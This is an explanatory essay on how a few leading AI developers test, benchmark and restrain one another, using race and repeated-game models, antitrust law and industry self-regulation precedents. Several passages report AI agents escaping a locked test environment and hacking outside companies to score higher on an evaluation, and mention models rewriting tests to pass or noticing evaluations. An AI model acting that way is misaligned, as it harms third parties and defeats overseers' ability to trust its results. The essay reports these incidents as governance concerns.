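# Mutual checking among a few leading AI developers and how wider access changes it

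## What mutual checking means and why so few companies lead

Mutual checking is the practice by which leading AI developers test one another's models, compare them by score and hold one another back. These companies build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. *Leading AI companies*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, credits the strongest systems to "a handful of companies". In late 2026 the leading developers are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are among the strongest models on general release.

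Most outsiders know a frontier model only as customers or through its developer's own report. A competitor might make a good checker because it employs people who build such models and has the computing power to test them at scale, but it also has a conflict of interest.

### Audits, benchmarks and restraint

An audit is an examination of a model, or of a company's practices, against a stated claim or standard. An audit in which one developer runs its own safety tests on another's model is called cross-testing. In the summer of 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic cross-tested each other's models and published the results.

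The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, distinguishes audits that confirm a developer's own assessment from audits that test the same claim by other methods. Confirmation can mean rerunning the developer's tests, which is most useful when a result falls just short of a danger threshold. It can also mean asking whether a test measures the right thing. For example, a quiz on pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology but reveal very little about the ability to make a weapon. A reviewer who reads only the test design will miss mistakes in how the developer ran the test. Cross-testing mostly falls into the second category, since the visiting company brings its own tests. An outside assessor may also supply expertise that the developer lacks.

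A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare models by score. When a developer launches a model, it usually publishes a table comparing the model's scores with its rivals', and a rival that doubts a figure can rerun the tasks. Outsiders test models too. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on work from its own office, according to its *Our latest work*.

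Restraint means delaying, limiting or safeguarding a model because others do so or demand it. For example, a developer shows restraint when it postpones a release because its main competitor has agreed to postpone one too. Such a promise is a conditional commitment because it depends on what rivals do. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive expressed support for a pause. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI companies from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, notes that all these calls would take effect only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China and the United States, stopped together on verifiable terms. No company offered to go first, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes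 from the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale that the company will host outside evaluators on its own account but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement.

Companies could also bind themselves through a self-regulatory body, which sets and enforces rules for its own industry. The Frontier Model Forum describes what its members do or are considering, but does not set or enforce rules for them. It says that prescribed standards for outside assessment do not yet exist.

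### How much a checker can see

The problems an audit can find depend on what the developer gives the auditor access to. A tester might want to know whether a rival's model cheats at programming, for instance by rewriting the tests its code is supposed to pass.

The lowest level of access is the public API (application programming interface), which lets a tester use a model through its developer's servers without possessing it. The tester sends programming tasks and reads the responses. This shows the product as customers use it, with the model and the filters around it working together, so a tester who gets a refusal may be unable to tell whether it came from the model or a separate filter. The developer can log every query and can change the model between tests.

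At the next level of access, the developer relaxes some safeguards for the tester's account. The tester can then see how the model itself tends to behave, which is roughly what a user would see after getting around the filters. Because the developer has to cooperate, it knows who is testing and when.

Current models write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer, but developers commonly show customers only a summary of those steps or nothing at all. A tester with the full text can look for a stated plan to alter the tests, or for a remark that the task looks like an evaluation, which the model's behaviour alone may not reveal. The text is still an imperfect record, because a model can act on considerations it never writes down.

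A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. A tester who has them can run the model privately, study the activity inside the network, and be certain that the same model is answering every time. The tester can also retrain the model to remove its refusals and measure the worst it can do. The weights are also the product itself, so a developer has reason enough to keep them from a competitor.

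Models used only inside a company raise a different problem, which is whether a checker may examine them at all. An outsider with excellent access to an older product learns nothing directly about the system now helping the company's own researchers. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. Companies may also restrict access to finished models. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and the institute counts it among the systems that companies thought too consequential to release without tight restrictions. Anthropic released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public in June 2026.

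Documents matter at every level. The Forum says an assessor repeating a developer's test may need a nearly identical version of the model and a full account of the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. Some of that may be a trade secret, which is hardest to share with a competitor.

### Why so few companies lead

The first barrier is the cost of training, although the final training run accounts for only a minority of it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on compute (computing capacity) for research and development. About $500 million went on the final runs that produced its released models, and the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Among smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute and Z.ai spent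 $216 million, each over a twelve-month period ending in 2025.

Those sums have since grown. Training costs at the frontier rise about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Two years at that rate would turn OpenAI's $500 million into roughly $6 billion. A second rough calculation gives $2.5 billion. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and this estimate assumes that half goes to research, as in 2025, and a tenth of that half to final training runs, as in 2024. Both figures are extrapolations and cover a year's final runs, not a single one, but each is more than ten times what MiniMax or Z.ai spent on all its research compute.

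Chips come next. Epoch AI measures each developer's supply in equivalents of the H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. Its estimates for December 2025 cover research, training and serving customers:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
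| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals for the top two overlap so much that their order means little. These five together probably had under half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, which put OpenAI's share at 10% to 15%. Ownership is more concentrated than use. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A newcomer could therefore find chips to rent, but renting a million at once would be hard.

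They also need somewhere to run. The largest site by power is Amazon and Anthropic's in New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is second by power but first by computing capacity, which is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and takes about two years to build. Money is not the only obstacle. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own chips, has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

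Anthropic's accounts illustrate the capital involved. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the company's stock market filing that it took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had operating expenses of $17.5 billion. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. In November it raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares, which *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) calls a record. Revenue helps fund further spending, and Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

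The number of staff needed is a smaller barrier. OpenAI planned to grow from roughly 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*, and many ordinary companies are larger. But the staff are expensive. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI attributed 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a model to research staff and 47% to 67% to hardware. Research staff also know which experiments failed. Most research compute goes to experiments, so this knowledge is very valuable to an employer who would otherwise have to repeat them.

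### Shared foundations

Rival models have shared foundations, meaning similar architectures, training data, methods, chips and staff. Nearly all large language models use a design based on the transformer and learn first from enormous collections of text, much of it from the public web. Developers then train them further with human feedback and with rewards for completing tasks.

The overlap is easiest to document for chips and staff. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so Google supplies companies it competes with. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Researchers also move between companies. *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025*, Keenable's unofficial tally from public reports, lists 27 moves among six frontier laboratories between January 2025 and August 2026, and it surely misses many.

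Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, creates another link. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu consider this very weak evidence of distillation, since the model could have learned this from AI-written text on the web.

It is harder to establish how far the leaders' training data overlap, because they do not publish full inventories. Their designs do differ. Epoch AI found that the delay before GPT-5.6 begins to answer grows with the square of the input's length, while for Claude 5 models it grows almost in proportion. That points to different engineering in either the models or the software that serves them. Shared foundations could still weaken mutual checking through correlated failure, in which two models or tests fail on the same cases more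 often than chance would produce. If a checker fails on the same cases as the model it checks, it will miss the model's faults.

### What "wider access" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three developments, and each puts something different in an outsider's hands.

Cheaper training lets more organisations build their own capable models, which gives them control of the whole system, including the training data. These followers can skip much of the leaders' exploration by reading their papers, studying or distilling their models, or just knowing that something is possible. Cheaper training also tends to shorten catch-up time, the delay between a capability's first appearance at a leading developer and its appearance elsewhere.

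When prices fall, more people can afford to query a model, but someone else still controls it. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and contract discounts affected its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Lower prices let a researcher run more tests, but they don't let the researcher examine the model more deeply, and the researcher can still lose access. The US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5 on national security grounds within days of the model's release in June.

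Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies. Users get nearly everything that a tester with the weights would have, though usually not the training data. This access covers only that model and does not extend to another company's closed models. The best open-weight models also trail the best closed ones, by six to seven months in cyber capabilities according to Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate.

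### Three views

One view is that the leading developers can usefully check each other, because they have the expertise and computing power to test a frontier model and a commercial reason to find a rival's faults. A second view is that they need an outside authority, because competitors under the same pressures cannot compel one another to disclose a fault or delay a release. A third is that wide access to models is the better check, because many independent users and researchers will notice and publicise faults that a few similar companies miss or prefer to keep quiet.

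Much of this disagreement is about facts. The case for mutual checking is strong if cross-testing finds faults that a developer's own tests missed, and much weaker if similar models tend to miss the same faults. Whether an outside authority is necessary depends a good deal on whether competitors have ever restrained each other or have mostly sped each other up. The debate over wide access depends mainly on how quickly other developers catch up, and how useful an audit, a benchmark or a promise of restraint among the leaders remains once they have.

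## The case for leading developers checking one another

The leading developers have the skill, computing power and commercial motive to find each other's faults, and there are few enough of them for each to keep track of what the others are doing.

The companies have made parts of this argument themselves. Discussing the 2025 cross-tests, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba asked "how the industry sets a standard for safety and collaboration" amid fierce competition, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, promised to develop standards with other developers "with or without government support". Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had called in July 2026 for a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority,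 through which American brokerages regulate themselves. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, quotes him as wanting testing to be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies now plan to set up such a body on their own.

None of them claims that mutual checking is enough. Lehane writes that industry standards should complement mandatory federal safeguards, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants legislation. The claim that a small group can watch itself therefore goes further than anything the companies have committed to. How far that claim holds still matters, because voluntary arrangements can start before Congress acts. In September 2026 the odds of any AI bill passing by the end of the year were slim, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI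 Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

### Skill and motive

Customers are poor judges of whether an AI system is safe. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares the problem to aviation software, which consumers also cannot evaluate directly. Regulators who cannot measure a system's risks may set rules that are too strict or too lax. A rival developer can assess those risks better than almost anyone, because it runs similar tests on its own models and its engineers have probably seen similar faults.

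A developer checking a rival's model may also look for problems in different places from the rival. Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that developers could avoid blind spots peculiar to one company by red-teaming one another's models, which means deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. The 2025 cross-tests had partly the same aim.

Felstead also wants developers to share reports of accidents and near misses. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) urged every frontier company to act as if this had happened to it, and acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. Another developer running the same kind of evaluation could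 use a detailed account of the escape within days.

Leading developers have mixed motives for checking one another's models. A company gains customers when a competitor's model turns out to be unsafe, so it has a reason to find faults and publicise them. But a bad enough accident could bring distrust and regulation on the whole industry, so the company also has a reason to get the faults fixed, though possibly without telling anyone else.

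Amodei also describes a gentler form of pressure, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practices. He thinks customers and the media can have a similar effect. Amodei is an interested party, and he gives no figures. This pressure also depends on recruits knowing what a company does, so it should work better for a published safety policy than for careful internal testing. Cross-testing could help by making more of that testing visible.

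Amodei admits that a safety-minded company can influence its rivals more when it leads, but that taking the lead also speeds up the field.

Having several strong developers also guards against any one of them becoming too powerful. OpenAI writes in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". According to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants no single country or company to accumulate outsized power. On this argument, merging all the leaders into one careful company would be a mistake even if it ended the race, because no equally skilled company would remain to check it.

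### Why small groups find it easier

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of why group size matters in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Members of a group often want something that would benefit all of them, including those who didn't pay for it. Suppose a safety measure costs one company 4 and is worth 15 to the industry because it prevents an accident that would damage everyone's reputation. If three equal companies share the benefit, each gets 5, so any one of them would pay the full cost. If fifteen share it, each gets 1 and nobody pays, although the industry would gain 11 overall.

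Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to act alone. In a somewhat larger group no member will do that, but the members are still few enough to notice when one of them stops contributing, and the group may succeed if it organises itself. The leading AI developers seem to be a privileged group for measures that involve little sacrifice. Anthropic, for instance, committed on its own to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. Slowing down involves a much larger sacrifice. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to pace development. They said that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one company from slowing alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each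 player does better by betraying the other, though both would be better off if they cooperated.

George Stigler's "A Theory of Oligopoly" (1964) examines how a group of companies that agree to keep prices high can police itself. Each company can profit by secretly undercutting the rest, so the agreement lasts only if the others can find out. They rarely see the secret price and have to infer it from where customers go. This is easier with few sellers. A company that keeps losing customers to one of its two rivals has good reason to suspect that rival of cutting prices, while in a crowded market the losses could be chance. Stigler considered publicly opened sealed bids ideal for catching price cutters, because every bidder sees every price.

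A broken safety promise is harder to spot than a price cut. Customers have to hear about a price cut for it to be worth making, and they pass the news on, but a developer can skip a test without anyone outside the company knowing. Several of the companies' proposals would make this harder to hide. OpenAI asks for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any promise about pace, although they would be third parties, not competitors.

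Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, apply this kind of reasoning to AI. In their model a developer cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety and defects if it does not. Write a for its payoff when both developers cooperate, b when it cooperates and the other defects, c when it defects and the other cooperates, and d when both defect. If p is the probability it gives to the other cooperating, it should cooperate when

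pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

Cooperation is therefore more likely when developers trust each other (high p) and gain a lot if both cooperate (high a). It is also more likely when they lose little by cooperating alone, gain little by exploiting a cooperative rival, and expect to suffer if neither cooperates.

Cooperation depends on the payoffs as well as on trust. With a = 3, b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1, again made-up numbers, even a developer certain that its rival will cooperate gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating, so no amount of trust is enough. If fines or lost customers reduce c to 2, cooperation is the better choice once p is above one half. Close competition pushes c up, because a small gain in speed can decide who leads. Three evenly matched developers may therefore find cooperation harder than three with a clear leader.

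Askell and colleagues acknowledge that industry self-regulation has a mixed record. They cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants on the industry's behalf, as more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. This may be because the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator, which can impose penalties.

### A model of the race

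*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models more precisely how the number of competitors affects risk. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

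A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the added danger only matters if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. With more teams, each is therefore less likely to suffer the consequences of its own recklessness. Each team chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that formula gives more than 1.

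When all capabilities are public, the risk depends on the gap between the top two teams. Suppose e = 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it by going just below 0.3, and would prefer this to losing. To avoid being undercut, the leader has to reduce its own safety to 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, so a narrow lead means a high chance of disaster.

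The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the following chances of disaster for e = 1 and μ = 2. These values are illustrative. Under them, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as raising its capability by half the full range.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
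| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk rises with the number of teams, which supports keeping the group small. Lower enmity (e) also reduces it. If e drops to 0.5, three teams face risks of 0%, 25% and 32% in the three columns.

Surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Complete ignorance is always the safest of the three cases, because teams that know nothing about their position cannot take extra risks when they happen to be weak or when a rival is close behind. The ordering in the table does have exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skimping on safety brings a large advantage. Extra teams can also lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take extra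 risks and a weak team is unlikely to win against four others.

This is awkward for mutual checking, which gives rivals information about one another. In the model, though, the information is about capability, and the teams cannot inspect one another's precautions or make a binding agreement about them. The harmful knowledge in the model is like a benchmark table that shows a competitor two points behind, rather than a report that a competitor's system ignores instructions. In practice the two are hard to separate, since a tester who watches a system misbehave on a difficult task also learns how good it is at the task. The 2025 cross-tests avoided most of this problem by using systems that were already public. Tests of unreleased systems would catch faults earlier but would also show a rival how far ahead or behind it was.

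Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could merge, which would reduce the number of competitors, or agree on common aims, which would reduce the enmity between them. For example, OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead points out that the charter gives no measurable criteria for when this promise would apply.

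### Holding back in a repeated game

*Racing to the Precipice* describes a single race with a finish line. Askell and colleagues think AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead. Cooperation is generally easier when the same companies interact repeatedly, because each can reward or punish what the others did last time.

A simple repeated game shows how much policing mutual restraint requires. In each period, a developer gets C if all of them hold back, D if it alone races, and P if they all race, where D > C > P. The others detect a breach with probability q in each period, and once they do, everyone races permanently. Each developer values a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1.

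A developer that breaks ranks gains D − C for as long as it gets away with it. Once caught, it loses C − P in every later period. Holding back pays when

δq(C − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(D − C)

With the illustrative values C = 3, D = 5 and P = 1, this becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). δ has to be at least 0.5 if the others are certain to detect a breach, and at least 0.8 if they have a one-in-four chance of detecting it each period. Developers with δ = 0.9 will hold back as long as q is at least 0.11. At that detection rate, a breach would go undetected for nine periods on average, but the eventual loss would still deter developers this patient from cheating.

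AI companies may not be that patient. δ reflects both ordinary impatience and the chance that there will be a next period worth caring about. If a developer sees a 20% chance in each period that someone will gain an irreversible lead, δ cannot be higher than 0.8, and q has to rise to 0.25. Askell and colleagues similarly warn that very rapid progress could make the race more like a game that companies play only once.

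The temptation D matters just as much. If D rises from 5 to 9 because the developers are nearly tied, the detection rate needed at δ = 0.9 rises from 0.11 to 0.33.

One argument for mutual checking is that it raises q. Cross-tests, shared incident reports and common measurements all make rivals more likely to notice a breach. Benchmarks can also help if developers have agreed to limit how fast their models improve, since a sudden jump in one company's scores is evidence that it broke the agreement. *Racing to the Precipice* implies nearly the opposite about knowledge of capabilities, because the developers in its race have no agreement to enforce and use such knowledge only to decide how much risk to take.

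The model's most serious omission is probably false alarms. If there is a 5% chance per period that the others wrongly conclude an honest developer has cheated, and everyone then races for good, holding back is worth less, and at δ = 0.9 the required q rises from 0.11 to 0.21. Such mistakes seem likely in AI safety, since companies may disagree about what counts as a breach or fall short without meaning to. Askell and colleagues mention that some forgiveness can stop an error from setting off a spiral of distrust, but forgiveness also weakens the penalty for cheating.

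The threat to race permanently may not be believable either, since it hurts the companies that carry it out as well as the one that cheated. The game also leaves out accidents that would end it for everyone and outsiders who might enter the race, and it treats all developers as identical. The inequality omits what honest companies lose while a breach goes undetected, although fear of that loss might keep them from joining at all. Even when holding back is worthwhile, everyone racing remains a stable outcome, because no developer gains by being the only one to stop.

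### Collusion

Stigler was writing about price-fixing, and the features that help a small group keep a safety promise also help it keep prices high. In the repeated game, suppose n equal sellers agree on a high price and split a total profit of 1 per period, so each gets C = 1/n. A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market, so D = 1, and a price war leaves P = 0. If cheating is certain to be detected, the agreement holds when δ is at least 1 − 1/n. This threshold is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.9 for ten.

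The same arithmetic that makes three developers well placed to hold one another to safety commitments also makes them well placed to form a cartel. The game counts only the companies' own payoffs, not the effects on customers or on anyone an unsafe model might harm. It therefore treats an agreement to test models properly the same as an agreement to delay cheaper ones.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the large AI companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse".

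Askell and colleagues answer this kind of worry by asking who gains from the competition that an agreement would end. Customers benefit from a price war, though companies dislike it, while a race to cut safety can leave customers, bystanders and the companies worse off. Developers can agree on a minimum level of safety and still compete over everything else. Lehane cites airlines as an industry where competitors already help one another on safety.

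American law draws a similar line, though not a very clear one. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing as illegal in itself but judge most other agreements by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. Felstead thinks most safety collaborations might survive that test, but that fear of a lawsuit could still discourage companies from collaborating. The two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, which left companies with less guidance.

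The leaders disagree about how much of a problem antitrust law is. Altman and Lehane say that OpenAI does not need an antitrust exemption to start working with its rivals on safety. Amodei says that some forms of coordination on the pace of development are legally difficult and will need government support. They may be talking about different activities, since sharing a test method carries very different legal risks from agreeing to slow down.

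In terms of the game, a good arrangement would make safety breaches, but not price cuts, easier to detect. Developers could exchange test results and incident reports while keeping prices, customers and release plans private. They could also publish what they exchange so that outsiders can see what they are discussing. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff is similarly narrow. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data.

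A joint pause is harder to separate from collusion, because the agreement itself limits output whatever its purpose. Felstead considers it possibly the most useful safety measure and one of the hardest to defend under antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects joint research, expressly excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, with a time limit and a process for review. A reviewer would have to decide whether the danger was real, relying for much of the evidence on the companies that had agreed to pause.

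## The case for an outside authority over them

That reviewer would need access to the companies' evidence and enough independence to reject it. People who favour an outside authority think the same kind of reviewer is needed for safety tests, incident reports and the other checks the companies have offered to run among themselves.

### Costs that fall on other people

An agreement between AI companies can stop them from undercutting one another on safety, but it gives them no reason to count losses that other people bear. Suppose a precaution costs 40 and prevents an accident that would cost the industry 15 and everyone else 100. Society as a whole gains 75 from the precaution, while the industry loses 25. Even if the companies trusted each other completely and never cheated, they would still agree to skip the precaution.

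Lawsuits can make a company pay for some of the harm it causes, but it cannot pay more than it owns, as the economist Steven Shavell pointed out in "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984). If a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $100 billion, but a developer worth $1 trillion can expect to lose only $10 billion. Shavell thought regulation works better when those responsible could not pay for the harm or would probably never be sued, and liability works better when companies understand the risks much better than a regulator does. Frontier AI seems to fit both descriptions, which may be why people disagree so much about regulating it.

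The victims of the July 2026 escapes were outsiders. OpenAI's agents broke into companies, and Anthropic's Claude models hacked three others during testing, according to *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026). Anthropic said Claude was running without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled". These two leading developers had the same risky practice, so neither was in a strong position to criticise the other for it. "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models," said Alan Chan, a research fellow at the think tank GovAI.

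A competitor also has no power to demand internal documents, question staff under oath or block a release. If a company refuses an audit, its rivals can complain in public or stop cooperating with it, but that may do the company very little harm. An agreement among the three leaders also doesn't bind Meta, SpaceXAI or anyone in China.

Incumbents might also write rules that mainly hurt smaller rivals. If a standard required a $5 million audit, the audit would cost 0.1% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, but 3.5% of what MiniMax spent in a year. The Trump administration dismissed the big companies' request for an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Government agencies sometimes favour incumbents too, especially when they rely on those companies for advice. But an agency usually has to publish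 its rules, and a court can strike them down.

### Who is asking for one

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, said in September 2026 that "no one thinks self-regulation is enough." He wants Congress to pass a law because monitoring "has to be a required thing", according to Reuters' *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* (2026).

Nick Clegg, an investor and former president of global affairs at Meta, had told a conference in Amsterdam three days earlier that companies could not go on "marking your own homework" for another 10 or 20 years. He wants minimum standards of transparency, testing and accountability for every company, though not necessarily tests before release, according to *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (Constantin, 2026). Much of his argument is political, since he thinks a public backlash, already visible in cancelled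 American data centres, will get worse without such standards.

In July 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act in Congress, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its first sponsors. Obernolte described it as "requiring transparency, independent evaluation, and timely reporting of serious safety incidents", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also from opposite parties, have pressed for a vote on their own bill.

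The British government has similarly warned that the country cannot rely on technology giants to police their own systems, according to Koopman (2026) in *AI minister warns tech giants cannot be trusted to police themselves*. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". This argument would hold even if the leading developers tested one another skillfully and honestly, because voters cannot remove those companies.

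### Nuclear operators, chemical companies and brokers

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors, some of them on loan from other plants, visit each plant regularly and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, so a badly run company is embarrassed in front of its peers. Joseph Rees studied the institute through interviews and documents in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that one more serious accident anywhere could end the industry.

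Safety did improve. In 2010 INPO's president told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical plant had about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and none by then. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed. Every American operator belongs to it, so there are no non-members to compare, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its own rules over the same period.

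The NRC can also close a plant, and Rees's account of Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania suggests that this power mattered a great deal. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board, and the top executives left. The plant owners' mutual insurer added pressure by requiring INPO membership.

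The operators also barely competed with each other. Most were local monopolies that could usually recover safety spending from their customers, whereas a cautious AI developer can lose customers to a faster one.

The chemical industry's programme had much weaker enforcement. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Later that decade the main American trade association required its members to adopt a code of conduct called Responsible Care. Companies assessed themselves, with no outside inspection in the early years and no real penalty for falling short.

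Andrew King and Michael Lenox measured the results in "Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions" (2000). They weighted the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government by how harmful each chemical is, then compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Their data covered about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Heavier polluters were also more likely to join, which suggests that some may have joined more for the reputation than for the discipline.

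Two later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, both published in 2013, complicate this. After adjusting for the fact that companies choose whether to join, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% but cut its accidents by about 69%. One possible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, AI developers may do well at policing faults that would hurt themselves but badly at policing faults that would mostly hurt other people.

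The law generally requires brokerages that deal with the public to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which can fine them or bar individuals from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to model on FINRA would lack government oversight, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

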